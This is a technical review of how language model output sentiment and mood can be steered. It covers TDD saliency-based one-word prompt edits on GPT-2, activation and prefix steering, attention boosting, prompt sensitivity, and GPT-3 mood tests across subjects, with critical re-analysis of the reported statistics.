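| also | 0.40 / 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

"Was" has the highest forward score, but only because an adjective can follow it. "Rude" has the highest backward score and the highest sum of the two. In each direction, the scores add up to 0.28, the gap for the whole prompt, because the intermediate gaps cancel out. Each score is therefore a word's share of the model's final preference, but that share depends on the order in which the words are added.

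The forward version runs the model once, while the backward version runs it once for every word. On GPT-2 Large, they took 0.019 and 0.08 seconds per prompt, respectively, so running time hardly matters for short prompts.

Unlike these equations, the code released with *TDD* (2024) computes the two probabilities as if the target and the alternative were the only words in the vocabulary. For example, probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 give a gap of 0.0001 by the equations but 0.33 in the code. In the waiter example, the code's method would give "rude" the top forward score instead of "was", because "rude" raises the negative list's share of the two lists' combined probability from 40% to 75%. The code covers only the saliency tests, with one target and one alternative at a time, so it does not show which version the steering experiment used.

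Those tests are the best evidence that the scores find influential words. Feng and colleagues blanked out a whole prompt, restored its words a fifth at a time in order of their scores, and measured how strongly the model preferred the target at each step, with 50% meaning no preference. On 11 sets of grammatical examples, GPT-2 Large averaged 70.0% with bidirectional TDD and 64.7% with the best older method, which estimates how much a small change to each word's vector would change the output. In a sentiment version, which put "It was" after a movie-review sentence, the figures were 63.3% and 56.3%. The test may favor TDD somewhat, because backward TDD also computes its scores by showing the model parts of a prompt.

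### From a score to an edit

To make GPT-2's output more positive, Feng and colleagues used the negative words in SenticNet, a public database of words and their sentiment, as targets and the positive words as alternatives. They then replaced the highest-scoring word in the prompt, the one that most pushes the model towards negative words, with "positive". The example prompt would become "The positive waiter was also".

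For negative output, the method swaps the two lists and inserts the word "negative". Swapping the lists reverses the sign of every score, so the method now replaces the word that pushed the model most towards positive words. In the waiter example, no word has an original score below zero, and "The" has the lowest, so the edited prompt would be "negative rude waiter was also". The method always replaces exactly one word, even if nothing in the prompt works against the desired sentiment.

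### The test on GPT-2

The test used 5,000 neutral prompts, most under ten tokens long, that Liu, Sap and colleagues had selected because GPT-2 continued them positively about half the time. GPT-2 added up to 20 tokens to each, and Hugging Face's sentiment classifier labeled the results. For comparison, Feng and colleagues put the same prompts into the style prompting and augmented style prompting templates of Reif and colleagues, with "positive" or "negative" as the requested style. They also tested two methods that control the model directly. A word filter stops the model from producing words on the SenticNet list for the unwanted sentiment, and FFNControl strengthens internal parameters that promote words with the wanted sentiment.

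| Method | Negative outputs | Perplexity | Positive outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48% | 24.8 | 52% | 24.8 |
| Style prompting | 51% | 25.0 | 55% | 25.2 |
| Augmented style prompting | 53% | 25.0 | 56% | 25.0 |
| Word filter | 52% | 25.3 | 57% | 25.1 |
| FFNControl | 82% | 24.8 | 68% | 28.5 |
| One-word edit with TDD | 87% | 25.6 | 78% | 26.3 |

The edit gained 39 points in the negative direction and 26 in the positive, while the two prompting methods gained between 3 and 5. A 3-point gain is small but probably real, since it is about three standard errors if each prompt had one continuation. Liu, Sap and colleagues measured 50.0% positive without steering on the same prompts, 2 points below the 52% here, so the gain from style prompting is not much larger than the difference between the two papers' baselines.

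The word filter did no better than the prompts, and it had a far smaller effect than changing a single word of the prompt. GPT-2 can evidently write text that the classifier labels negative without using words from SenticNet's negative list, so blocking individual words in the output is a weak way to control sentiment.

The edit needs no training, and it raised perplexity by only 0.7 in the negative direction and 1.5 in the positive, so the text did not become gibberish. The method of Liu, Sap and colleagues steers more strongly. It adjusts GPT-2's word scores using two further models, one trained on positive movie reviews and one on negative ones. It reached 94% positive and 96% negative on the neutral prompts, but perplexity rose from 29 to about 46. The reviews came from the same collection as the classifier's training data, which probably inflates these percentages.

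Feng and colleagues also had three people rate the outputs for 300 prompts, from 1 to 5, on text quality and on how strongly the target sentiment was present. The ratings did not cover style prompting, augmented style prompting or unsteered GPT-2, so there are no human ratings for the comparison that matters most here. The word filter can serve as a rough baseline, since the classifier placed it only 4 or 5 points above no steering. On presence of the target sentiment, the edit scored 3.98 and the word filter 3.66 when the target was negative, and 3.72 and 3.32 when it was positive. Text quality was nearly the same for both methods, with the edit at 3.41 and the filter at 3.42 for negative sentiment, and 3.32 and 3.38 for positive.

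The human raters' judgments therefore supported the classifier's result that the edit worked, but the difference they saw was modest. By the classifier's scores, the edit beat the word filter by 35 points for negative sentiment and 21 for positive, whereas the raters saw a larger advantage for positive sentiment than for negative. This may be because the word "negative" itself affects the classifier's score more than a reader's judgment, although a sample of 300 prompts with no reported margins of error cannot establish that.

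### How much the choice of word matters

Feng and colleagues argue that the edit works mainly because TDD finds the right word to replace. They tested this by inserting the same words in places chosen by other means. In one control, they gave the words of each prompt random scores. In another, they swapped the target and alternative lists, so that the edit meant to make a text positive replaced the word that contributed most to positive sentiment. They also chose the word with two older saliency methods, both based on gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to small changes in each word's vector.

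| How the replaced word was chosen | Negative outputs | Positive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No word replaced | 48% | 52% |
| TDD with the lists swapped | 80% | 71% |
| At random | 81% | 72% |
| Size of the gradient | 84% | 70% |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's vector | 85% | 75% |
| TDD | 87% | 78% |

Replacing a randomly chosen word with "negative" or "positive" gained 33 of the 39 points in the negative direction and 20 of the 26 in the positive. So about 85% and 77% of the improvement came from putting that word somewhere in the prompt, which contradicts the claim that the gain comes primarily from finding the right word to replace. Choosing the position with TDD added the other 6 points in each direction. That is too large to be chance with 5,000 prompts, so the TDD scores do help.

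The swapped lists support this reading, because they direct the edit to what should be the worst word to replace, yet the result is only 1 point below random choice. The two controls are also consistent with each other. In a prompt of eight tokens, a random choice picks TDD's preferred word one time in eight. For the average to be 81%, the other seven words must average about 80%, which is what the swapped lists gave. The same calculation for the positive direction gives 71%, which also matches. One word in each prompt seems somewhat better to replace than the rest, and the rest seem much alike.

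None of these controls separates the effect of removing a word from the effect of inserting one. Replacing the top-scoring word with a neutral word would show the effect of removing it, and adding "positive" without deleting anything would show the effect of the insertion. A rule such as "always replace the last word" would also be a useful comparison, since it needs no saliency method. A parallel test used 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and only blanked words out. Blanking the top-scoring 15% of tokens cut GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.49 to 0.20, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen tokens and 0.41 for augmented style prompting.

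The position of the replaced word may matter more for other models. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model about nine times the size of GPT-2 Large. They drew 5,000 neutral prompts from the same web collection. Without steering, 53.6% of the outputs were negative and 46.4% positive. The edit with TDD raised the negative share to 75.4% when steering toward negative sentiment, and the positive share to 59.9% when steering toward positive. These gains of 22 and 14 points were little more than half the gains on GPT-2.

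All the methods inserted the same words and differed only in where they put them, but the results varied widely. The lowest rates were 69.3% for negative sentiment, from AT2, and 59.9% for positive, from TDD. The highest were 89.7% and 81.5%, both from the researchers' own method, Attention Bias Optimization, which scores each word of the prompt by learning how much extra weight the model would have to give it to make a chosen output more likely. These gaps of more than 20 points are about three times the range on GPT-2. On Mistral, finding the right word may therefore be as important as Feng and colleagues claimed, although TDD was not especially good at finding it. Zhang and colleagues did not include a random-word control, so we can't tell how much of even the best result comes from the insertion alone, or whether TDD's 59.9% is better than choosing a word at random.

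They also found that TDD is poor at identifying the relevant words in long prompts. They hid a sentence containing a made-up password in a long stretch of irrelevant text, asked the model for the password, and measured how much of the total saliency fell on the hidden sentence, the question and the general instructions. With 1,000 tokens of context and Llama 2 as the model, TDD put 15.6% of its saliency on those parts, compared with 7.5% if it had been spread evenly over all the words. At 4,000 tokens the figures were 3.4% and 1.9%. Attention Bias Optimization did better, with 41.8% at 1,000 tokens and 18.8% at 4,000, but it also put most of the saliency on irrelevant text. A method that finds the best word among eight may therefore be of little use for a document, where one inserted word would presumably have less influence anyway.

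### What happens to the prompt

The paper illustrates positive steering with the prompt "In the end, that probably means simply". TDD gives "simply" the highest score, and the edited prompt reads "In the end, that probably means positive".

The original prompt introduces a plain statement of something's consequence, which could be good or bad. The edited prompt already describes the consequence as positive. The edit also changes the grammar, because "means simply" can lead into a clause or a noun, but "means positive" needs a noun, as in "positive change" or "positive results". GPT-2 can complete the phrase by supplying one, and the sentence is then about something positive. Feng and colleagues call "simply" a potentially negative trigger, which describes its effect on GPT-2's probabilities, though few readers would find the word itself negative.

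The edit here also changes the last word of the prompt, just before the generated text. In the middle of a longer prompt, the inserted word would have to influence the continuation from further away, and the grammar would not force the next word in the same way.

This makes the comparison with style prompting somewhat uneven. A request for a positive text leaves the user's words alone, whereas the edit gives the model a different text to continue, often one that already states an opinion. The edit turns what Liu, Sap and colleagues would class as a neutral prompt into something closer to a positive one. This is useful for learning how strongly one word affects a model, and it might be adequate for generating varied text when the exact opening doesn't matter. It would work poorly for handling a customer's complaint or a document to be summarized, because "The positive waiter was also" no longer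 contains the complaint.

An inserted sentiment word also complicates the measurement. If the classifier's input included the prompt as well as the continuation, every edited text would contain "positive" or "negative", and the label might change even if GPT-2's continuation did not. Feng and colleagues report the sentiment of "the generated outputs", which probably means the continuation alone, but they do not say so outright, and their released code does not include the steering experiment. The scores don't resolve this, because inserting the word at random positions would work well whether the word affected the classifier directly or led GPT-2 to continue with the same sentiment. To separate the two effects, one could attach the edited prompts to the continuations that GPT-2 wrote for the original prompts and score the combined texts. Any rise in the success rate would then come from the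 inserted word alone.

Even a classifier that reads only the continuation may mistake a topic for a sentiment. Both inserted words have technical uses, so the classifier might label a continuation about a positive test for a disease as positive, even though the news is not good. GPT-2 may also repeat a word it has just read, and a text containing "negative" is likely to be labeled negative whatever its tone. Human ratings partly guard against these errors, and they also show an effect, though a smaller one than the classifier's figures suggest.

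### Why the rewriting prompts hardly moved GPT-2

On LaMDA, augmented style prompting gave 80% to 91% of rewritten reviews the requested sentiment. On GPT-2, the same kind of prompt produced 53% negative outputs with negative sentiment requested and 56% positive outputs with positive sentiment requested, compared with 48% and 52% without steering. The two experiments differ in at least three ways. GPT-2 Large has less than 1% of LaMDA's 137 billion parameters. GPT-2 had no extra training on dialogue, unlike the better of the two LaMDA versions. And Feng and colleagues gave the model fragments to continue, but used a template made for rewriting.

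The lack of this extra training is the easiest difference to assess, because Reif and colleagues tested LaMDA before and after it. The base version still reached 80% with the augmented prompt and did better than the dialogue version with the zero-shot prompt. A large model can therefore respond to these prompts without the extra training, although the base version's original training data included some forum posts and dialogue. The extra training might have helped GPT-2 somewhat, but its absence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

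Model size matters for rewriting. With the augmented prompt, GPT-3's largest version was more than twice as accurate as its smallest. But a model as small as GPT-2 can make some use of the template. Suzgun and colleagues had GPT-2 Large turn positive Yelp reviews negative, and it succeeded 79% of the time when the prompt included four examples of that change, although this prompt was few-shot rather than augmented.

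That leaves the mismatch between the template and the task. The style prompt for the earlier example would read:

```
Here is some text: {In the end, that probably means simply}.
Here is a rewrite of the text, which is positive: {
```

Unlike a review of a bad meal, this fragment contains no opinion for a rewrite to reverse, so it is hard to say what its positive version would be. A model that followed the pattern would write another short fragment, close the brace, and fill much of its 20-token allowance with something else. The classifier would then have to label a few neutral words positive or negative, so a rate near 50% would not be surprising.

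The seven examples in the augmented prompt do not solve this problem. Three of them are fragments, such as "next to the path" and "against the tree", so they do show the model how to handle incomplete text. But they turn one fragment into another of about the same length, and none of the seven examples continues a sentence. The prompt therefore helps with the format of a different task from the one in the test.

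GPT-2 may also have continued the text without following the template. The perplexity of its outputs rose only from 24.8 to between 25.0 and 25.2, and the measures of word variety stayed the same to two decimal places. A switch from writing continuations to writing rewrites in braces would probably have caused a larger change. This is weak evidence, since different texts can have the same perplexity, but it fits the small effect on sentiment.

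No experiment changes only the task or only the size of the model. The closest comparison is between GPT-2 Large's 79% on complete reviews and the 53% negative outputs on fragments. Both results come from the same model family, and the large difference suggests that the mismatch caused much of the poor result on fragments. But the prompts that scored 79% also contained examples of the requested change. Separating the causes would require running the augmented prompt on GPT-2 with complete reviews, and on a much larger base model with the 5,000 fragments.

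A fairer test of prompting on GPT-2 would use a request that suits a model trained only to continue text. For example, the opening "Here is an enthusiastic account of what happened", followed by the fragment, would naturally lead to a positive continuation. The request that Han and colleagues gave T5 was closer to this, and T5's 68% on neutral prompts is well above the 55% and 56% GPT-2 reached with the rewriting templates. T5's training on tasks may explain part of the difference, but GPT-2's two figures are still a poor measure of how much an instruction can change the sentiment of a continuation.

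## What an instruction changes inside the model

The rewriting templates had little effect on GPT-2, but instruction-tuned models often respond to a plain request such as "Respond with clearly positive sentiment", even when it comes hundreds of words before the output. A request can have an effect at that distance because the model computes every new token from all the text before it. Recent experiments have measured how a request changes that computation, and some have altered the computation directly to see whether the output also changes.

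### How later words draw on the instruction

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal values, and updates these values in a series of layers. In each layer, a token's values change partly through calculations on those values alone and partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

For each token, the model scores how relevant every earlier token is to it. If $s_j$ is the score of earlier token $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector that token $j$ contributes, the current token receives

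$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This is a weighted average, so extra weight on one token leaves less for the others. Each layer does many of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads.

Here is a made-up case with three earlier tokens, one from an instruction to be cheerful and two from the text. Each contributes a single number, positive for cheerful content and negative for gloomy content.

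| Earlier token | $e^{s}$ | Weight | Contribution | Weight × contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful (instruction) | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| soup | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| cold | 2 | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |

The total is −0.4. Without the instruction, "soup" and "cold" would each have half the weight, and the total would be −1.5. The instruction raises the total but leaves it negative.

Treating sentiment as one number has some basis inside the model. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that a single direction in the internal values captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. When they removed that direction, a model classifying movie-review sentences lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. The model evidently collects sentiment at punctuation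 marks and names, which have none of their own, and can use it when processing later words.

An instruction can affect a distant word even if the model doesn't attend to the instruction directly when generating that word. The instruction may already have changed the internal values of the tokens in between, and it has also influenced the words generated so far. An instruction placed before a review can change the internal values of every word in the review, while one placed after it can only affect what follows.

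### The same reply with and without the instruction

To isolate the effect of a prompt, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write a reply with an instruction in its prompt, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. The words of the reply were identical in both runs, so any difference in the internal values had to come from the instruction. For token $i$ of the reply, the difference at a given layer is

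$$\Delta_i = A_i^{\text{with}} - A_i^{\text{without}}$$

and its length measures how strongly the instruction acts on that token.

They measured these differences for instructions to show one of three traits: "evil", "sycophantic" (flattering the user) or "hallucinating" (making things up). The results are therefore only indirect evidence about sentiment.

In sycophantic replies from Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction changed the values of some tokens a great deal and of others hardly at all. It had the strongest effect at sentence punctuation and at branching points, where the reply could either show the trait or not. After "I want to assure you that I", for example, a reply might continue with agreement or with doubt. If sentiment works the same way, an instruction to be positive should matter more after "The soup was" than after "The", but the experiment did not test this.

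Activation steering usually adds one fixed vector $z$ with the same strength at every token, which is clearly not what the prompt did. Heyman and Vandeputte built an imitation whose strength varies:

$$A_i + \alpha \, \max(0,\; w \cdot A_i + b)\, z$$

The direction $z$ is the same for every token, but each token's internal values determine how far to move along it. Training sets $z$, $w$ and $b$, and $\alpha$ adjusts the overall strength. In the version closest to prompting, training minimized the squared difference between the imitation's internal values and those produced by the prompt. For the personality traits, the researchers kept only coherent replies that showed the trait, so the imitation learned only from instructions that worked and can't be used to explain why an instruction fails.

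Closeness is scored as the length of the mismatch divided by the length of the prompt's own effect, so 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy on Llama 3.2 3B, the closest imitation acted in every layer. From the tenth layer on, it matched the original instruction's effect more closely than a reworded instruction for the same trait did.

Adding a fixed vector in one layer produced an error above 1 at that layer, which is worse than doing nothing. The error then fell below 1 because later layers partly restored the uneven pattern. The next table shows why this matters for the replies, giving a language model's ratings of how strongly they expressed the three traits at the level of coherence that prompting achieved.

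| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the intervention's strength added 9 to 25 points when it acted in one layer. When it acted in all layers, the difference ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5. So an intervention can produce the same behavior as the prompt without copying the prompt's uneven effect. The learned vectors also don't show how the prompt works, because the two all-layer methods reached similar internal values with vectors that had little in common.

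The imitation did less well on instructions about format, such as writing everything in lowercase. Across four models, the all-layer version that matched internal values followed these instructions 49% to 71% of the time, compared with 62% to 86% for the prompt. Some of the instructions included a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction can't convey. But the imitation still trailed the prompt on all four models when the researchers left those instructions out. A request for a positive tone is probably closer to a personality trait than to a format, given what Tigges and colleagues found. A request to make a review positive while keeping its facts has two parts, so one direction may not be enough.

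Another experiment also found that a fixed vector accounts for only part of what an instruction does. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under two instructions, for example one asking for a story's topic and one asking for its emotion. The difference in internal values was tiny in the early layers and grew with depth. The researchers then transformed the values produced under the first instruction to resemble those under the second, and let the model continue from there. Adding a fixed vector made the answers more like those to the second instruction. But to nearly recover how the second instruction grouped the texts, they needed a transformation that also mixed the internal values with one another. Because these instructions asked about existing content, the model had to pick out different information, which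 may require a more complex change than adjusting tone does.

### A change that stops after one token

An instruction appears once, but most activation steering intervenes at every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked in *One Token Can Be Enough* whether a brief intervention could have a similar effect. They first proved that, in a single attention head and under certain conditions, changing an existing token's internal values can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

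In the soup example, we can remove "cheerful" and keep the total the same by changing "cold". We give "cold" the combined $e^s$ of the two tokens, which is 3, and their weighted average contribution, which is (1 × 4 − 2 × 3) / 3, or −2/3. The total is then 3 × (−2/3) / (3 + 2), or −0.4, as before. The match is exact only for the current token and others that score the earlier text in a similar way. The example also covers only one head in one layer, so it does not prove that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model. In measurements on OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, the mismatch tended to grow as the prompt got longer.

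Zhu and Zhu's method, prefix steering, applies a steering vector starting at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or a few tokens. Later tokens are not steered directly, but they can draw on the altered values through attention. Zhu and Zhu tested the method on four models and five tasks. For the sentiment task, they derived the vector from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. They gave each model a negative sentence from a movie review, and another language model judged whether the reply was clearly positive.

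Across the tasks, steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and it reduced the models' accuracy on unrelated questions less. A plain instruction to respond positively also did well on sentiment. A lasting change in the output therefore doesn't require steering every token.

The experiment doesn't show how the effect persists as the model generates more tokens. For example, after the researchers steered the last token of a harmful request, one model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Later tokens may have drawn on the altered values, or the word "Sorry" may have been enough to make a refusal likely. Zhu and Zhu leave both explanations open. One could separate them by keeping the altered values and replacing the opening words with neutral ones. For ordinary instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte already held the words constant in their comparison,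 and the internal values still differed. The generated words therefore can't be the only way the effect persists there, though they may account for much of it.

### Giving the instruction more weight

In the soup example, the instruction had the right content but too little weight. Multiplying its $e^s$ by five would raise its share from 0.2 to 0.56 and the total from −0.4 to about 1.6. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* tests this idea on real models. It keeps the wording the same and adds a constant to the score of every instruction token in all heads and layers.

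In the emotion task, Llama 3 8B answered 50 questions, some factual and some subjective, as if it felt a given emotion. An answer succeeded if an emotion classifier scored the requested emotion above 0.5. The researchers chose the size of the boost on separate questions and required the answers to remain reasonably fluent.

| Emotion | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction with extra weight |
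|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 20% | 38% | 66% |
| Sadness | 2% | 60% | 94% |
| Fear | 0% | 50% | 92% |
| Anger | 0% | 70% | 78% |
| Disgust | 4% | 98% | 98% |
| Surprise | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 4% | 69% | 88% |

Because only the weight changed, the extra weight must have caused the large gains for joy, sadness and fear, though with 50 questions the 8-point gain for anger could be chance. The large gains are the most direct evidence that an instruction can fail because the model gives it too little weight. They are weaker evidence that the model had ignored the instruction, because some of the original answers may have expressed the right emotion too mildly to pass the cut-off, and the boost may have exaggerated it. For example, one boosted answer to a question about art includes written-out sighs and sobs, which a classifier would easily detect.

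Joy is the closest of the six to positive sentiment, and the plain instruction did worst on it, gaining only 18 points over no instruction. A third of the answers still failed with the extra weight, so low weight can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a contented answer to a factual question isn't joyful enough for the classifier to label it as joy.

Giving the instruction more weight also leaves less for the question. Average fluency stayed nearly the same, at 1.74 out of 2 compared with 1.76, but for sadness it fell from 1.82 to 1.48. A competing method, SpotLight, guarantees the instruction a minimum share of the attention. It succeeded 93% of the time on average, but at a higher setting, one of its answers to the art question expressed deep sadness and did not discuss art.

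### Why one wording works better than another

Two instructions with the same meaning can produce quite different internal values. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put questions into 12 templates that differed in wording but not in meaning and compared the results layer by layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the internal values for two such prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Some of this growth may only reflect the fact that internal values tend to get larger with depth. To relate the distance to the output, they used the approximate limit

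$$|\Delta \log p| \le \lVert \nabla \log p \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the difference in internal values, and the gradient $\nabla \log p$ measures how quickly the log probability of the next token changes as those values change. When Liu and Chu forced the difference to zero at a chosen layer, the outputs became less sensitive to wording, so the difference is at least part of the cause of that sensitivity.

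But the formula only limits how far apart the two probabilities can be. Neither it nor the experiments on traits and emotions show which wording gives the desired word the higher probability. For instance, the base version of LaMDA did better with "more positive" and "more negative" than with "happier" and "sadder", and nothing in these studies would have predicted this difference.

Attention boosting could narrow down the cause of the gap. If extra weight on "happier" and "sadder" closed it, the model had probably given those words too little weight. If the reviews only became more emotional, without becoming more positive or negative about the restaurant, the problem would be how the model interprets those words.

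## The same mood requested for different subjects

A request for an angry tone may work for one subject and fail for another. *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI has since retired that model, so its scores are dated, but few later experiments have varied both the subject and the wording of a request for a mood.

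### The experiment on GPT-3

Lu and colleagues wrote 288 short prompts, each with one constraint on the structure or style of the text. The styles included tone, which they defined as the writer's attitude to the subject, and mood, which is how the text makes the reader feel. A typical request for a mood was "Write a passage about love that makes the reader feel angry". They then replaced "love" with "life" or "humanity", and separately tried three other wordings of the request about love. Unlike in summarizing, the model had no source text to stay faithful to, so it could choose content that suited the mood.

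GPT-3 wrote ten texts for each prompt. Three crowd workers read each text along with a definition of the style, and rated from −2 to 2 how far they agreed that it fulfilled the prompt. Averaged over subjects and wordings, the scores were 1.58 for optimistic passages and 1.41 for happy ones. Sadness scored 1.23 as a tone and 1.12 as a mood, while fear scored 0.92 and anger 0.72. Humor scored −0.11, which means that on average the raters slightly disagreed that those passages fulfilled the prompt.

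| Mood | Love, standard wording | Love, three other wordings | Life | Humanity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1.57 | 1.30 to 1.40 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Sad | 1.27 | 0.90 to 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Fearful | 0.57 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Angry | 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.72 |

With the standard wording, the anger score was 0.37 for love, 0.80 for life and 1.20 for humanity. Rewording the request about love changed the score almost as much. Asking for a passage "with an angry mood" raised it to 0.93, and changing "feel angry" to "feel anger" raised it to 0.83, but starting with "Create" instead of "Write" lowered it to 0.20. The happiness score stayed between 1.30 and 1.57 throughout.

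Happiness may have been so stable because GPT-3 tends to write cheerfully about love, life and humanity even when no mood is requested. Lu and colleagues did not have raters judge the happiness of such passages, so the baseline is unknown. If an ordinary passage about love would have scored 1.0 for happiness and −1.5 for anger, the request for anger changed the text more than the request for happiness did, despite its lower score.

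The means also depend on the mix of prompts. Four of the six prompts for each mood were about love, the subject with the lowest means for fear and anger. Weighting the three subjects equally raises the mean for anger from 0.72 to 0.86 and the mean for fear from 0.92 to 1.14, about the same as for sadness.

### How far to trust the differences

Lu and colleagues measured how well the raters agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

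$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among all the texts. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The raters reached 0.31 over all styles, so ratings of the same text differed 69% as much as ratings picked at random. A common rule of thumb is that the value should be at least 0.67. The score of a single text is therefore very unreliable, although an average of 30 ratings is much steadier.

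The paper gives a spread for each mean, such as ±0.41 for anger about love, and calls it a standard error. That label must be a mistake. The largest spread for any tone or mood is 1.17, and a standard error of that size over ten texts would require a standard deviation of 3.7, while ratings between −2 and 2 can't have one much above 2. The numbers do make sense as standard deviations of the ten texts' average scores. On that reading, the standard error of the difference between anger about love and anger about humanity is

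$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41^2}{10} + \frac{0.62^2}{10}} \approx 0.24$$

The difference is 0.83, or about 3.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. The difference between love and life is 0.43, only 1.3 standard errors, and could easily be due to chance. The best and worst wordings about love differ by 0.73, or 1.9 standard errors. This is also weak evidence, because the highest and lowest of four scores will usually differ somewhat even if all four prompts work equally well.

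Fear is a better example of dependence on subject. It scored between 0.57 and 0.77 across all four wordings about love, but 1.40 for life and 1.33 for humanity, so changing the subject mattered more here than rewording the request.

The best evidence that wording matters comes from another part of the experiment, where Lu and colleagues used two prompts to ask for flowery writing about writing a paper. One asked for a "flowery passage" and the other for a passage "with a flowery writing style". One prompt scored 1.03 and the other −0.13, again a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. So GPT-3 could be quite sensitive to wording in open writing, as smaller models were in rewriting, but the scores for anger are not enough to establish this.

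These calculations already account for disagreement among raters, which adds to the spread, but not for texts that are near-copies of each other. When Lu and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, all ten humorous passages about love began in one of two ways, so they were in effect two passages. The five with one opening averaged −0.13, and the five with the other averaged 1.4. The main experiment used a higher temperature, which gives more varied texts.

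### Style tied to subject, and style mistaken for subject

GPT-3 easily wrote functional prose about writing a paper, scoring 1.67 and 1.53 with the two wordings, but scored only 0.27 and 0.40 when the subject was sunsets. One sunset passage that was meant to be functional described the beautiful colors and the clear sky. A passage about strawberries that was meant to be flowery listed their fiber, vitamins and manganese.

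Lu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate styles with the subjects they usually accompany. People often write lyrically about sunsets and informatively about the nutrients in fruit. They also write many happy and sad passages about love, and presumably few that are meant to make the reader angry. If so, "love" in a prompt would make gentle words more likely, and "angry" would have to outweigh that effect. This is plausible, but Lu and colleagues did not check it against the training data.

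The second failure is treating the requested style as the subject. When asked for a passage about love that makes the reader angry, GPT-3 wrote that love "can also be a source of anger and frustration", that people can get angry when a partner doesn't meet their needs, and that the reader should be aware of this. Nothing in the passage would make anyone angry, whereas a story about a man who gambles away his wife's savings and then blames her for it might.

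The same thing happened with humor. In one passage, the model wrote that love is sometimes "downright hilarious", and a story with a "Comedy" plot was about two lovers who both wanted to be comedians. Lu and colleagues saw this more often with the styles that scored badly, and suspect that the model describes a style when it can't produce it.

A classifier that mistakes a topic for a sentiment might well count the angry passage about love as a success. Human raters are less likely to make this mistake, but they may still make it. The humorous passages that averaged 1.4 all opened by remarking that love can be "quite funny at times", though the rest of the text may have been more humorous.

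It is hard to predict which requests will fail. The crowd workers also rated how difficult each prompt would be to fulfill, and these ratings had a correlation of only −0.15 with GPT-3's scores. For instance, they thought a comedy plot would be easy, but GPT-3 did very badly at it.

### Adding help to the prompt, and other models of the time

Lu and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt. The first was a definition of the style, such as "A humorous tone is a light, playful, and funny tone." The second was a demonstration, which placed a joke about life before the request for a humorous passage about love. In the joke, the narrator regrets not getting rich from a lemonade stand. The third was the same demonstration with an explanation of why the joke is funny.

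All three raised the average score, mainly by improving the humorous passages, but the results were still far from good. The test covered only seven prompts, one for each kind of style, and the only mood tested was fear. It therefore provides some evidence that an example on one subject can help with another, at least for humor, but none about anger.

The same seven prompts gave much worse results on three large open models of the time, OPT, BLOOM and GLM.

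| Model | Unusable outputs | Mean score | Implied mean of usable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 0% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| OPT | 53% | −0.94 | 0.26 |
| GLM | 57% | −1.01 | 0.30 |
| BLOOM | 71% | −1.41 | 0.03 |

The unusable outputs, including some that only repeated the prompt, automatically received −2. The last column is calculated from the other two. For OPT, the 53% of outputs that were unusable contribute −1.06 to the mean of −0.94, so the other 47% averaged about 0.26. Most of the gap between these models and GPT-3 therefore comes from outputs that were not answers. Lu and colleagues suggest noisier training data and a lack of training on instructions as causes. They also had to set shorter length limits for these models. The usable texts were still worse than GPT-3's, but the comparison mostly shows how much the success of a plain request depends on the model being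 trained to follow instructions.

### Newer tests that vary the subject

Few recent tests keep the requested mood fixed and report results by subject. In the most direct one, *AI with Emotions* (Ishikawa and Yoshino, 2025), nine models answered ten questions in each of 12 emotional states. The prompt specified each state with two numbers, for how pleasant and how energetic it is. Together the numbers define a direction on a plane, with excitement and boredom pointing roughly opposite ways. An emotion classifier labeled each answer, and the researchers converted the label into a direction on the same plane. The score is the cosine of the angle between the requested and detected directions, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite emotion.

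| Question about | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 70B | Mean of all nine models |
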